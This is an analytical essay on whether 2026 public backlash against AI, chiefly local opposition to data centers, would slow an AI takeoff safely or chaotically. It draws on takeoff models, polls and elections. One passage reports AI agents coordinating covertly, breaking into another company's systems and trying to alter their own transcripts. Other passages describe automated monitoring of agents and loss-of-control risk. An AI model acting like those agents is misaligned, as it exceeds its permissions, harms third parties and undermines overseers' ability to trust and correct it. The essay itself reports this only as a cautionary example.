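# Would political backlash slow an AI takeoff safely or make it more chaotic?

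## What takeoff and backlash mean, and what a safe slowdown would require

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about whether it would last months or decades, and some expect AI to remain an ordinary technology that societies absorb as they absorbed the internet. Those who expect a short takeoff worry that it would leave too little time for work on alignment and oversight. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Oversight is people's ability to see what the systems are doing and to correct or stop them.

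Public hostility to AI has become a political force, most visibly in the 2026 revolt against new data centers, which house the chips that run AI. Some people who worry about takeoff hope this hostility will slow it. Others expect it to come too late, target the wrong things, and provoke either badly made bans or a rush by governments to override it. It is hard to judge between these views while "takeoff", "backlash" and "safe" have no fixed meaning.

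### The loop that would drive a takeoff

The case for a fast takeoff starts from the possibility that AI may learn to do AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. As AI systems get better at research and development (R&D), they add to the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems, and the cycle repeats. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, provided a small example when it found faster ways to multiply matrices. Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying matrices, so such a discovery can make the next model cheaper to train.

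Only some of the gains in such a loop need factories and construction sites. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) splits the past decade's growth in "effective compute", the amount of useful computation available to AI, into three factors. Each year, computing power per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5, spending on chips by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is a little over 11, which the paper rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase. The first two factors depend on chip plants, power and buildings, while a better algorithm can run on chips that are already installed.

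A software-driven takeoff is an intelligence explosion that comes mainly from better algorithms run on existing chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this kind because a company can use an improved system for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. If the supply of chips stopped growing, algorithms improving at their historical rate would still triple effective compute each year. The actual rate would probably be lower, since researchers found many of those improvements by using ever more chips.

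Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find. For a world in which AI does all AI research, Chan and colleagues write the growth rate of software quality, A, as c·A^(λ−β), where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra progress extra researchers bring, and β measures how quickly discoveries become harder as the software improves. If λ is larger than β, so that their ratio r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Earlier estimates by Ho and Whitfill average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about seventeen months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

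That calculation is fragile. In two of the three AI subfields that Ho and Whitfill studied, the 90% interval for r extends below 1, where the loop fades out. Their data also come from years when chip supplies were growing quickly, which probably makes r look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips. The calculation leaves out shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on these obstacles mixed. They accept that r must eventually drop below 1 because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

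### How far AI already does AI research

The most-quoted measure of automation comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic rated none of the measured work as AL5.

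Anthropic reported the 26% figure itself. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, Claude studied how staff and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels.

A share of tasks also doesn't measure speed. On September 22, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's own measurements gave no sign that AI had lastingly doubled the speed at which the company develops models. This too is Anthropic's report on itself, though it said external testing agreed. Both claims can be true, because speeding up one part of a process leaves the slower parts to set the pace. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the slow part at Anthropic is now human review of the code Claude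 produces.

Estimates differ on how much faster people must work before overall progress doubles. Anthropic estimated in the spring that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a far lower requirement, with people working around five times as fast, though its author offers this as a guess.

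METR, an outside nonprofit in Berkeley that tests the abilities of AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August 12 to October 29 and published its findings on November 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Employees who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, which illustrates how poorly productivity estimates measure overall pace.

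*Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), from the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, reports METR's warnings about the result. METR's wider range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. On a simple reading, the AI-driven part is about 1.7 times, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had said in September it could not see, so the two findings are closer than the headlines suggest.

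Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but defended them, saying the details could show others how to go faster. The best reading for now is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, with people still directing the work.

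Oversight is already changing as a result. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Chan and colleagues warn that people who withdraw from the research may lose the expertise to notice when something has gone wrong.

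Their example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 internal agents to work on security tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A warning shot is an alarming incident like this one that falls short of catastrophe and shows the public a danger it might otherwise hear about only from experts.

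### The stages of backlash

Backlash means public hostility to AI that turns into votes, protest, stigma, law or sabotage. It usually builds in stages, and a country can stay at any of them for years.

Unfavourable opinion is the negative view of AI that people express to pollsters. Salience is the weight they give AI, relative to issues such as rent, wages and war, when they vote or act. A voter may distrust AI companies but never choose a candidate for that reason. In organized mobilization, people spend time and money on the issue by forming groups, filling public hearings, striking or funding a challenger. Binding policy is a law, regulation, court order or permit refusal that a company cannot lawfully ignore.

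American gun law shows how wide the gaps can be. Large majorities have supported background checks on all gun sales in polls for years, but Congress has not enacted them. Opponents care more, vote on the issue more reliably, and need only enough senators to block a bill.

Public opinion about AI becomes salient when an event makes the issue feel immediate, such as a warning shot, a layoff or a higher electricity bill. Salience leads to mobilization when people have someone nearby they can pressure. Someone who objects to a local data center can attend a hearing, organize with neighbours who share the grievance, and appeal to an official who can block the project. People who fear that a laboratory will lose control of its next model have none of these options, though they may be more frightened. Mobilization produces binding policy only if the institution under pressure has the right powers.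 A county board can refuse a building permit, but it can't control what a company trains in an existing building.

In September 2026, AI risk drew national political attention but did not lead to new regulation. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes how anxiety about existential risk grew after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Public alarm, even with support from part of the industry, does not produce a statute when the president who would have to sign it objects.

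The stages do not always come in order. Legislators sometimes act on expert advice and pass binding policy on an issue few voters follow, with hardly any movement behind it.

Backlash can also lead to sabotage and violence instead of policy. This takes no majority and little organization, since a handful of people can cut a cable or attack an executive even if nearly everyone who shares their worries condemns them. Political deadlock is one plausible cause, because someone who believes the stakes are total and sees hearings and elections change nothing may conclude that lawful means have failed. A long delay between AI becoming a prominent public issue and binding policy could therefore be dangerous in itself, even though it looks calm to the companies.

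### Four tests for a slowdown

Capability restraint means deliberately slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI for safety. Backlash can slow AI without anyone intending it, so a slowdown should be judged by its effects rather than its supporters' aims. A slowdown is safe to the extent that it is timely, aimed at frontier development, adjustable as evidence changes, and not offset by rivals or overrides.

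A slowdown is timely if it takes effect while people still direct the research and can use the extra months for alignment and oversight. Safety requirements would be in time if they were in force before any company fully automated its research, but too late if enacted a year afterward. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

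A slowdown is aimed only if it slows frontier development, meaning the training of the most capable systems and their use in building successors. Pausing specific AI research workloads inside data centers, one option that Chan and colleagues raise, would meet this requirement, but a ban on chatbots in schools would not, even if it benefited students.

A slowdown is adjustable if officials can tighten, loosen or end it as they learn more. For example, regulators could lift a pause in steps as companies meet published safety requirements. A moratorium (a legal halt, usually temporary, on approving or building data centers) is not adjustable if it expires on a fixed date regardless of new findings. Ending a slowdown abruptly also risks overhang, in which chips or algorithms that piled up unused can allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

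A slowdown is offset when somebody else makes up the lost progress or a higher authority overrides it, for example by using a federal law or executive order to set aside local or popular resistance. Two leading countries would avoid this if they slowed down together under an agreement that each can verify. If a single company stopped alone, its competitors would make up the lost progress. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has made this argument about itself, holding that a pause by one laboratory would simply change who leads. Chan and colleagues add the case of a badly designed rule that lets a government slow every company except the one it favours.

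"Safe" and "chaotic" therefore describe a slowdown's outcomes, whatever the motives behind it. Residents angry about water and noise might help bring about a safe slowdown, while a movement devoted to AI safety might bring about a chaotic one, with sudden bans, quick reversals and research moving to places with less scrutiny. The tests also don't settle whether a slowdown is worth having, since delay postpones benefits such as new medical treatments.

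Most real slowdowns will pass some of these tests and fail others. A town's moratorium on data centers may be timely, and adjustable if the council reviews it every year, but leave research on existing chips unaffected and push the developer to the next county. A national law passed after a disaster may be well aimed but too late. The tests can also conflict, because giving officials more discretion to adjust a slowdown makes it easier for a government that wants to win an AI race to end it.

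## How large the backlash of 2026 is and what it asks for

The most-quoted measure of the American backlash is the number of data center projects that local opponents blocked or delayed. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 from January to March, worth about $130 billion. In those months the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833, across 49 states, and their petitions collected over 235,000 signatures.

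### What the $130 billion measures

Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, which The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026) describes as an AI research firm. Data Center Watch calls itself a consulting firm that helps clients evaluate the political risks to large projects. It publishes its totals for free and sells the project-level data, so it has a commercial interest in clients taking those risks seriously. This is a reason to treat its totals with care, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

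The dollar figures add up what developers said they would invest. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* counts only projects with "publicly disclosed values", which makes its total too low. Counting delays together with cancellations pushes the total up, because a campus that opens a year late is included at its full price. The tracker's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, separated the two: over about two years, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. If the same proportions held in early 2026, only about $37 billion of the $130 billion was blocked outright, though the mix may well have changed.

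It is also hard to say how much of a delay the opponents caused. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a developer that withdrew plans for a 250-megawatt campus in Wake County, North Carolina. The company blamed changes to the zoning ordinance, but residents had also spent months petitioning and speaking at public meetings. The tracker's own report lists other obstacles to construction, including regulatory compliance, scarce utility capacity and an aging grid.

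News outlets give different totals for 2025 because Data Center Watch's year-end update gives two, $152 billion in one paragraph and "at least $156 billion" in another. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) uses the higher total and reports that the first quarter of 2026 roughly matched it. According to the headline of Rogelberg's article, the quarter exceeded all of 2025, but neither total supports that.

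The previous record quarter is a better comparison. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* counted 20 affected projects worth $98 billion between late March and June 2025. Over the next nine months, the value of affected projects rose by about a third, while their number nearly quadrupled. The average value fell from almost $5 billion to about $1.7 billion, so opponents were contesting many more projects of ordinary size.

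The early-2026 surge did not continue at that pace. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's figures for April to June, when the value of affected projects was about half the previous quarter's. The number of opposition groups barely changed, reaching 843. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that another tracker, Relae, counted 16 stopped projects from July to September, twice as many as in the previous quarter. That implies about eight for the spring, when Data Center Watch counted 45. Most of the gap probably comes from what each firm counts, since stopped projects are much rarer than delayed ones. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in the third quarter at an estimated $64 billion.

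Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), which draws on satellite images, found that developers started work on 38 gigawatts of capacity in the latest twelve months, twice as much as in the previous twelve. Starts fell 28%, from a record 11.7 gigawatts in the second quarter to 8.4 in the third, then picked up again in October. These figures don't show whether the blocked buildings would have mattered to frontier AI.

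### Pauses in towns, counties and states

Opponents have had more success with local governments than with states. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported more than 300 temporary and permanent restrictions since 2023, the vast majority from 2026 and most in the Midwest and South. By October 7, KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) reported that nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had a moratorium or ban. In mid-November, ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) put the number above 500 for 2026 alone. ABI is a consultancy promoting a report, and it counts places that "restricted" data centers as well as those that banned them. The increase from KGTV's count to ABI's may therefore partly reflect a looser definition, but the growth over the summer is too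 large for definitions to explain.

Most of these measures are short pauses. Denton, Texas, stopped approvals for 90 days, and Marshalltown, Iowa, stopped taking applications for four months. WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026) describes a year-long pause in a North Carolina town and notes that 56 other municipalities in the state already had one. Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026) reports that an 18-month moratorium in Memphis failed on a 6–6 tie before the council passed a 135-day version by 7 votes to 5. Boise adopted a moratorium when nobody had applied to build a large data center there. A count of 500 gives all of these equal weight and includes places that no developer was considering.

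Councils prefer pauses to bans partly for legal reasons. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) explains that a permanent ban would almost certainly fail in court, because it would exclude a lawful use of land. Councils therefore suspend applications while they write standards on noise, water or distance from homes. Even a pause can fail in court if state law gives the council no power to adopt it, or if the council skipped a required step such as proper public notice. Aton (2026) points out in *Coming to a county near you* that the number of local governments is a problem for the industry, which has to lobby hundreds of them and adapt to different rules in each.

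State legislatures considered many more data center bills than they enacted. Data Center Watch counted more than 300 in the first six weeks of 2026, and proposals for a statewide moratorium in 14 states. Maine went furthest in the spring. In April its legislature passed a pause on permits for facilities drawing 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The Next Web reports that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project with strong local support in the town of Jay. She did sign a separate law that denies data centers state tax incentives.

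New York became the first state with a freeze on large data centers. Its legislature had passed a one-year pause on permits by mid-June, and Governor Kathy Hochul's pause followed in mid-July. Aton found that other governors and legislators were hesitant to copy it, though cities and counties in most states went ahead with their own. President Trump said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to Tom's Hardware.

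### The November 3 elections

Voters in the midterms had an unusual number of chances to decide on data centers directly, and they sided against developers almost every time. Greenwood reports that Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American elections, counted at least 50 local measures in 13 states over the whole year. Voters had decided 47 of them by November 4, 46 in favour of tighter control. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) covers only November 3 and counts 41 measures in 10 states, with 40 going the same way. The two counts of decided measures differ by six votes held earlier in the year, all won by data center opponents.

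Other published figures for the same day are less exact. Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) counts at least 38 jurisdictions that voted for limits or bans, which would be lower than a count of measures if some places voted on more than one question. Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson (2026) refer to 40 moratoriums in *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next*. The total is right, but many of the measures were milder than moratoriums. The most common type in the Midwest was a cap on electrical demand, usually 25 megawatts. Others gave residents a vote on major projects or paused approvals for 180 days. Ballotpedia also counts the defeat of a pro-development proposal as a vote for limits.

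A 25-megawatt cap still keeps out the data centers that matter most to AI companies. According to Cleanview, construction began in October on a 720-megawatt campus for Anthropic in West Virginia.

The 46-to-1 record overstates how one-sided national opinion is, because measures get on the ballot where opponents are organized. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, so no vote took place, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Mason, Michigan, a petition challenged an ordinance, and the council repealed it before voters could decide. The rapid growth in the number of measures is harder to discount. Ballotpedia knew of five in April and at least eight in August, and the total for the year reached 50.

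The backlash's effect on who holds office is less certain. Democrats won a majority in Congress, and Eurasia Review's *Technology Injunctions*, an opinion article, attributes this largely to public dislike of data centers. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa made data centers a theme of her campaign for governor against Greg Abbott, attacking the 20-year tax breaks that came with his 2015 invitation to the industry. *Technology Injunctions* calls her pitch successful but gives no vote count. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm whatever the issues, so the Democratic gains alone are weak evidence that data centers swayed voters.

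Cleanview found that after the election, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had promised or already imposed a pause. Those states hold 41% of the country's planned data center capacity. Most of the pledges would affect projects not yet under construction.

Exit polls give some evidence of voters' motives. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* summarizes the network's own exit poll, in which large majorities opposed a data center in their community. Most of those opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a local data center but still voted Republican, which suggests that many of them put party loyalty above the issue. The research firm SSRS conducted a larger poll of 39,938 voters for the Associated Press and other news organizations. According to Eurasia Review, 76% would oppose a new data center in their community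 and 56% called data centers a "crucial or major" factor in their vote.

That 56% is high for an issue that hardly figured in national politics two years earlier, but it is a weak measure of salience because respondents could presumably call several issues major without showing which they would put first. The contrast with 2025 is clearer. When Democrats did well in that year's elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia, observers suspected that electricity prices and data centers had helped, but Fortune (2025) noted that no exit poll had tested this. Before that, the issue had decided elections only in scattered towns. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data center.

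### Bills, water and noise

The complaints have been fairly constant since the first counts. Data Center Watch's earliest report listed higher utility bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. It also found that opponents on the left tended to stress the environment and those on the right tax breaks, while both worried about power supply. According to Rogelberg, Republicans also complain about secrecy and about developments changing the character of a place.

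Pew asked Americans the same questions about data centers in January and August 2026, and the share answering "mostly bad" rose on every one.

| Mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

Quality of life rose most, by 19 points. Jobs rank far down the list, but the question was about the employment a data center brings to its area, not about AI replacing workers, so the low figure doesn't show how much people fear being replaced.

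Evidence supports some of the anger about electricity bills. A Cornell University study in *Nature Energy*, described by CBS News, examined four large power grids from 2020 to 2025 and found that data centers had raised wholesale electricity prices unevenly, with lower-income rural households hit hardest. The companies dispute the complaints about water, and Microsoft says its newer designs use about as much water as a restaurant. Residents have reason to be sceptical, since Tom's Hardware reports that one project used 29 million gallons over fifteen months before low water pressure alerted its neighbours.

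Organizers have turned these complaints into a program about local power. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials adapted from a toolkit by the AI Now Institute, sets out ways to stop, slow and restrict data centers. It describes AI as a project by large corporations to gain control over the economy and daily life. The remedies in its introduction are stricter permits, more disclosure and fewer subsidies. Totoni and colleagues, who wrote the article on organizers, see taking these town-by-town fights to state and federal government as the movement's next challenge. Two of the three, both researchers at the University of Pittsburgh, interviewed 25 participants between July and September for a study of local campaigns. Many of the people involved had never tried to influence local government before.

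In the November measures, voters decided on power use, farmland, incentives and the pace of approvals. None of the common themes that National Law Review identifies in the measures concerns what the data centers' computers are used for. A developer that paid for its own power plant, recycled its cooling water and built far from homes could meet most of these objections and still train any AI model.

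### Opposition to a building and worry about AI

Polls on AI measure at least three attitudes that are easy to confuse: opposition to a nearby data center, worry about AI in general, and support for limits on the most advanced systems.

Opposition to nearby data centers is the best-documented part of the backlash, and it grew quickly. A September 2025 poll cited by Fortune found 44% of Americans willing to welcome one near them. By June 2026, a Heatmap Pro poll found seven in ten opposed, according to Rogelberg, and The Next Web reports the same share from Gallup. Pew's August figure is lower, with 60% saying they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable with a new data center in their area and 7% very or extremely comfortable. The wording explains some of the difference, since Pew let people answer "somewhat comfortable", as 19% did, and another 12% had not heard of data centers.

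This attitude is common in both parties and in every type of place. In Pew's survey, 68% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were uncomfortable, and the figures for cities, suburbs and rural areas were all between 57% and 63%. People who live near a data center held about the same views as people who do not. Fortune (2026) cites an advisory firm's finding that only 8% of opponents live near one. Pew, which measured distance, found that 42% of all adults were within five miles of an existing or planned site. The two surveys evidently use different definitions of "near", but under either one, personal experience of noise or low water pressure cannot explain most of the opposition. People are reacting to news about electricity prices or to AI itself, or they distrust technology companies.

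CBS's exit poll somewhat supports the last of these. Most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and those voters opposed a local data center, while people who expected AI to help society were more open to one. A vote against a data center may therefore partly reflect worry about AI. The poll doesn't show which attitude came first, and "harm" could mean lost jobs, cheating in schools, fake videos or human extinction.

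Polls also suggest broad support for limits on advanced AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Accepting somewhat slower development is a long way from wanting a halt, and people have acted much more on their opposition to data centers than on their support for AI limits. Opponents of data centers have filled hearings, circulated petitions and won 46 local votes, but none of those votes was on how companies train or test their models. Nearly all the evidence that people cared strongly in 2026 is about data centers, so it shouldn't be read as a mandate for restraining AI capabilities.

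Data centers also face resistance outside the United States. The Next Web reports that Denmark has paused new grid connections for them, and in Finland conservationists have objected to Google's clearing of 330 hectares of forest for a site at Muhos. Attitudes to AI itself vary much more between countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey that Stanford University's AI Index publicized, 83% of respondents in China thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% in the United States. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and respondents may hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes. Still, the gap is wide enough that public pressure like that in the United States seems unlikely to slow Chinese developers at the same time.

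## The argument that resistance buys time for safety

People who hope the backlash will buy time for safety usually rely on four claims. Making advanced AI safe takes more time than a fast takeoff would allow. Public resistance slows the companies that build the most capable systems. Researchers and officials spend the extra months on alignment and oversight. And the world does not become more dangerous while they work. If any of these is false, the delay could be worthless or even harmful.

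### Why safety work needs time

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for capability restraint in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Developers build AI in stages, and at each stage they need to learn enough to be sure that the next generation of systems won't destroy or disempower humanity. If the next generation arrives before then, they fail. Carlsmith thinks this happens in some realistic scenarios, and that anyone who agrees but still rejects restraint is in effect saying "our plan is to die".

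Carlsmith accepts much of the argument that AI could do safety research quickly. A core reason he wants to automate alignment research is that human researchers are scarce and slow. But he argues that the amount of time available still matters, even if AI does nearly all of the research, because some experiments can't be hurried and the same AI systems would be speeding up work on more capable successors.

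Above all, he wants governments and companies to be able to slow down if evidence shows that they need to, which he calls "building the brakes". He is unsure how feasible restraint is, and warns that badly executed efforts could polarize people without making anyone safer. He also rejects the view that safety advocates should abandon technical research and campaign only for restraint. But he thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, and limited, temporary restraint is all the backlash has achieved so far.

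The argument assumes that people could lose control of advanced AI. Carlsmith states this assumption openly and asks sceptics what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds about the risk. The argument gives no reason for delay to someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology.

Among people who worry about losing control, estimates of the time needed vary. Rodriguez and Cox summarize an interview about "Plan A", a scenario in which governments pause AI development in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts, and can extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. According to their summary, alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, and the interviewee expects people won't solve it in time.

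Safety work takes time, but a slowdown is better measured by how far safety research gets before the next, more capable system arrives than by how many months it lasts. If a slowdown holds back safety and capability research equally, developers will know no more when that system arrives than they would have without the slowdown.

### Whether resistance slows the frontier

The boldest version of the claim that resistance would slow AI relies on moral stigma. People tend to treat harmful things as evil and to avoid anyone connected with them. If enough people lose their jobs to AI, or if criminals and abusers use it in ways that shock the public, a career in AI could become as shameful as one in arms dealing.

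Stigma could lead many researchers to leave AI companies for well-paid work in cybersecurity or video games. Investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons could add AI to the list. Law firms, banks and cloud providers could turn AI companies away to protect their reputations. Governments would also find it easier to ban something that voters already thought was wrong, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s. Supporters of this argument think stigma could slow AI more than a formal moratorium, because people would enforce it on one another without waiting for inspectors.

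The events of 2026 give little support so far to the idea that stigma will slow AI development. Funding and suppliers are still available, and data center construction grew over the past year despite the opposition. Opponents have mostly targeted data centers, and a town that rejects one does not necessarily shun the people who write the software. If stigma did drive researchers out, those who care most about moral disapproval would probably leave first, and those who remained could be less worried about doing harm. To slow development, stigma would also have to spread to countries such as China, where public attitudes to AI are much warmer.

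A more modest argument relies on three effects that don't require anyone to become an outcast. First, a worried public makes it easier for insiders to speak out. People who leak evidence of a danger risk their careers and sometimes prison, and they are more likely to do it if they expect others to care. In the early 1900s, American journalists who exposed the abuses of industrial monopolies found eager readers, and their reporting helped Theodore Roosevelt act against those companies. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 showed how much attention an insider can now attract, but no regulation followed.

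Resistance also affects what companies promise. Firms like to appear to share the public's values, and investors and regulators can hold them to the commitments they make. This has had mixed results in the oil industry. ExxonMobil published a report on its climate risks in 2018 after sustained pressure from investors, but BP, which had rebranded itself "Beyond Petroleum", went on producing oil. A safety promise is even harder to keep if it slows a company down while its competitors carry on, which is Anthropic's objection to pausing alone.

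Opposition can also slow AI development by adding friction. It is better at stopping things than at starting them, because defenders of the status quo need to win at only one point in a long process. San Francisco and Boston banned their own agencies from using facial recognition, and years of protest helped to stop the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Even failed proposals may lead companies to spend more on safety, or at least on public relations, if they think an official will eventually single them out for punishment.

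Political resistance is most effective at slowing projects that need permits, such as pipelines and new data centers. A training run in an existing building usually needs none, so resistance in 2026 delayed far more construction than research.

The growth factors estimated by Genewein and colleagues give a rough idea of the most that resistance to construction could achieve. If it stopped worldwide spending on AI chips from growing, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 a year, compared with about 11 now. If AI progress depended only on effective compute, advances that would have taken a year would then take about nineteen months, and probably longer in practice. Seven extra months for every year would be a real gain, but the backlash has come nowhere near stopping that growth in spending.

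Resistance is also unlikely to slow AI at a steady rate, and its effect may be strongest just after an accident. Accidents make people more hostile to AI, and hostile voters demand rules. If the rules work, accidents become rarer and the public loses interest, which makes it easier for companies to get the rules weakened.

### Who would use the extra time

Delaying AI development does not ensure that companies will use the extra time for safety work. If a county rejects a data center, the company that wanted to use it has fewer chips than it planned and must choose what to cut. Safety researchers need chips too, and a company that is afraid of falling behind may well protect the training of its next model instead. Resistance to construction could therefore slow safety work along with the company's other work.

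A well-designed rule could avoid this by allowing alignment research to continue while restricting other work. Carlsmith regards making this distinction as one of the hardest parts of restraint, and points out that shutting down all AI development would stop much of the research that the delay was meant to allow. Local moratoria apply equally to buildings used for safety experiments and buildings used to train more powerful models.

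A slowdown would help more directly if the danger in AI development comes from overwork. At Anthropic, where human review of code has become the slow part of the process, a slower pace would give reviewers time to catch up. But managers could also use the time to automate the review. The outcome depends on what the company wants or what a regulator requires.

Companies can also pause voluntarily. Carlsmith calls one version "burning a lead", in which a company that is ahead of its competitors slows down and spends the time on safety without falling behind. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But it can last only as long as the lead, and Bostrom says that it is unclear who is ahead at present and that any lead amounts to a small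 number of months.

How well a company uses a pause probably depends on why it paused. After an incident in its own systems, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company has a specific fault to repair and some way to tell whether the repair worked. General public anger gives it a reason to look careful but no particular problem to solve. Public pressure might still make it embarrassing to resume before the repair is finished.

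Some critics of delay object that time does not improve institutions. A legislature that can't understand AI now may understand it no better in two years, and the companies will still be competing. On this view, campaigners who win a delay only postpone the decision, and the same people will make it.

A good reason to value delay is that technical knowledge accumulates even when institutions don't improve. If researchers find a reliable way to detect deception in an AI system, a deadlocked legislature can't undo the discovery. But the method may fail on later systems with a different design, and somebody still has to make companies use it. Even if institutions don't improve in most ways, a government could use the time to draft and test a few emergency measures, as Chan and colleagues recommend.

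### What happens during the wait

Existing AI continues to spread while frontier development slows. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of running a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They list tasks that could become cheap, including finding nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, and drafting patches for them. This would help both defenders and attackers. A slowdown in research on algorithms would weaken the fall in costs, while a moratorium on new data centers would leave much of it in place.

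Waiting also carries a risk unrelated to AI accidents. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) might cure. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a heart patient who can have a dangerous operation now or wait for a better surgeon and risk dying first.

His model begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is x, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the promised benefit. If success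 would add only 20 years, it drops to 33%.

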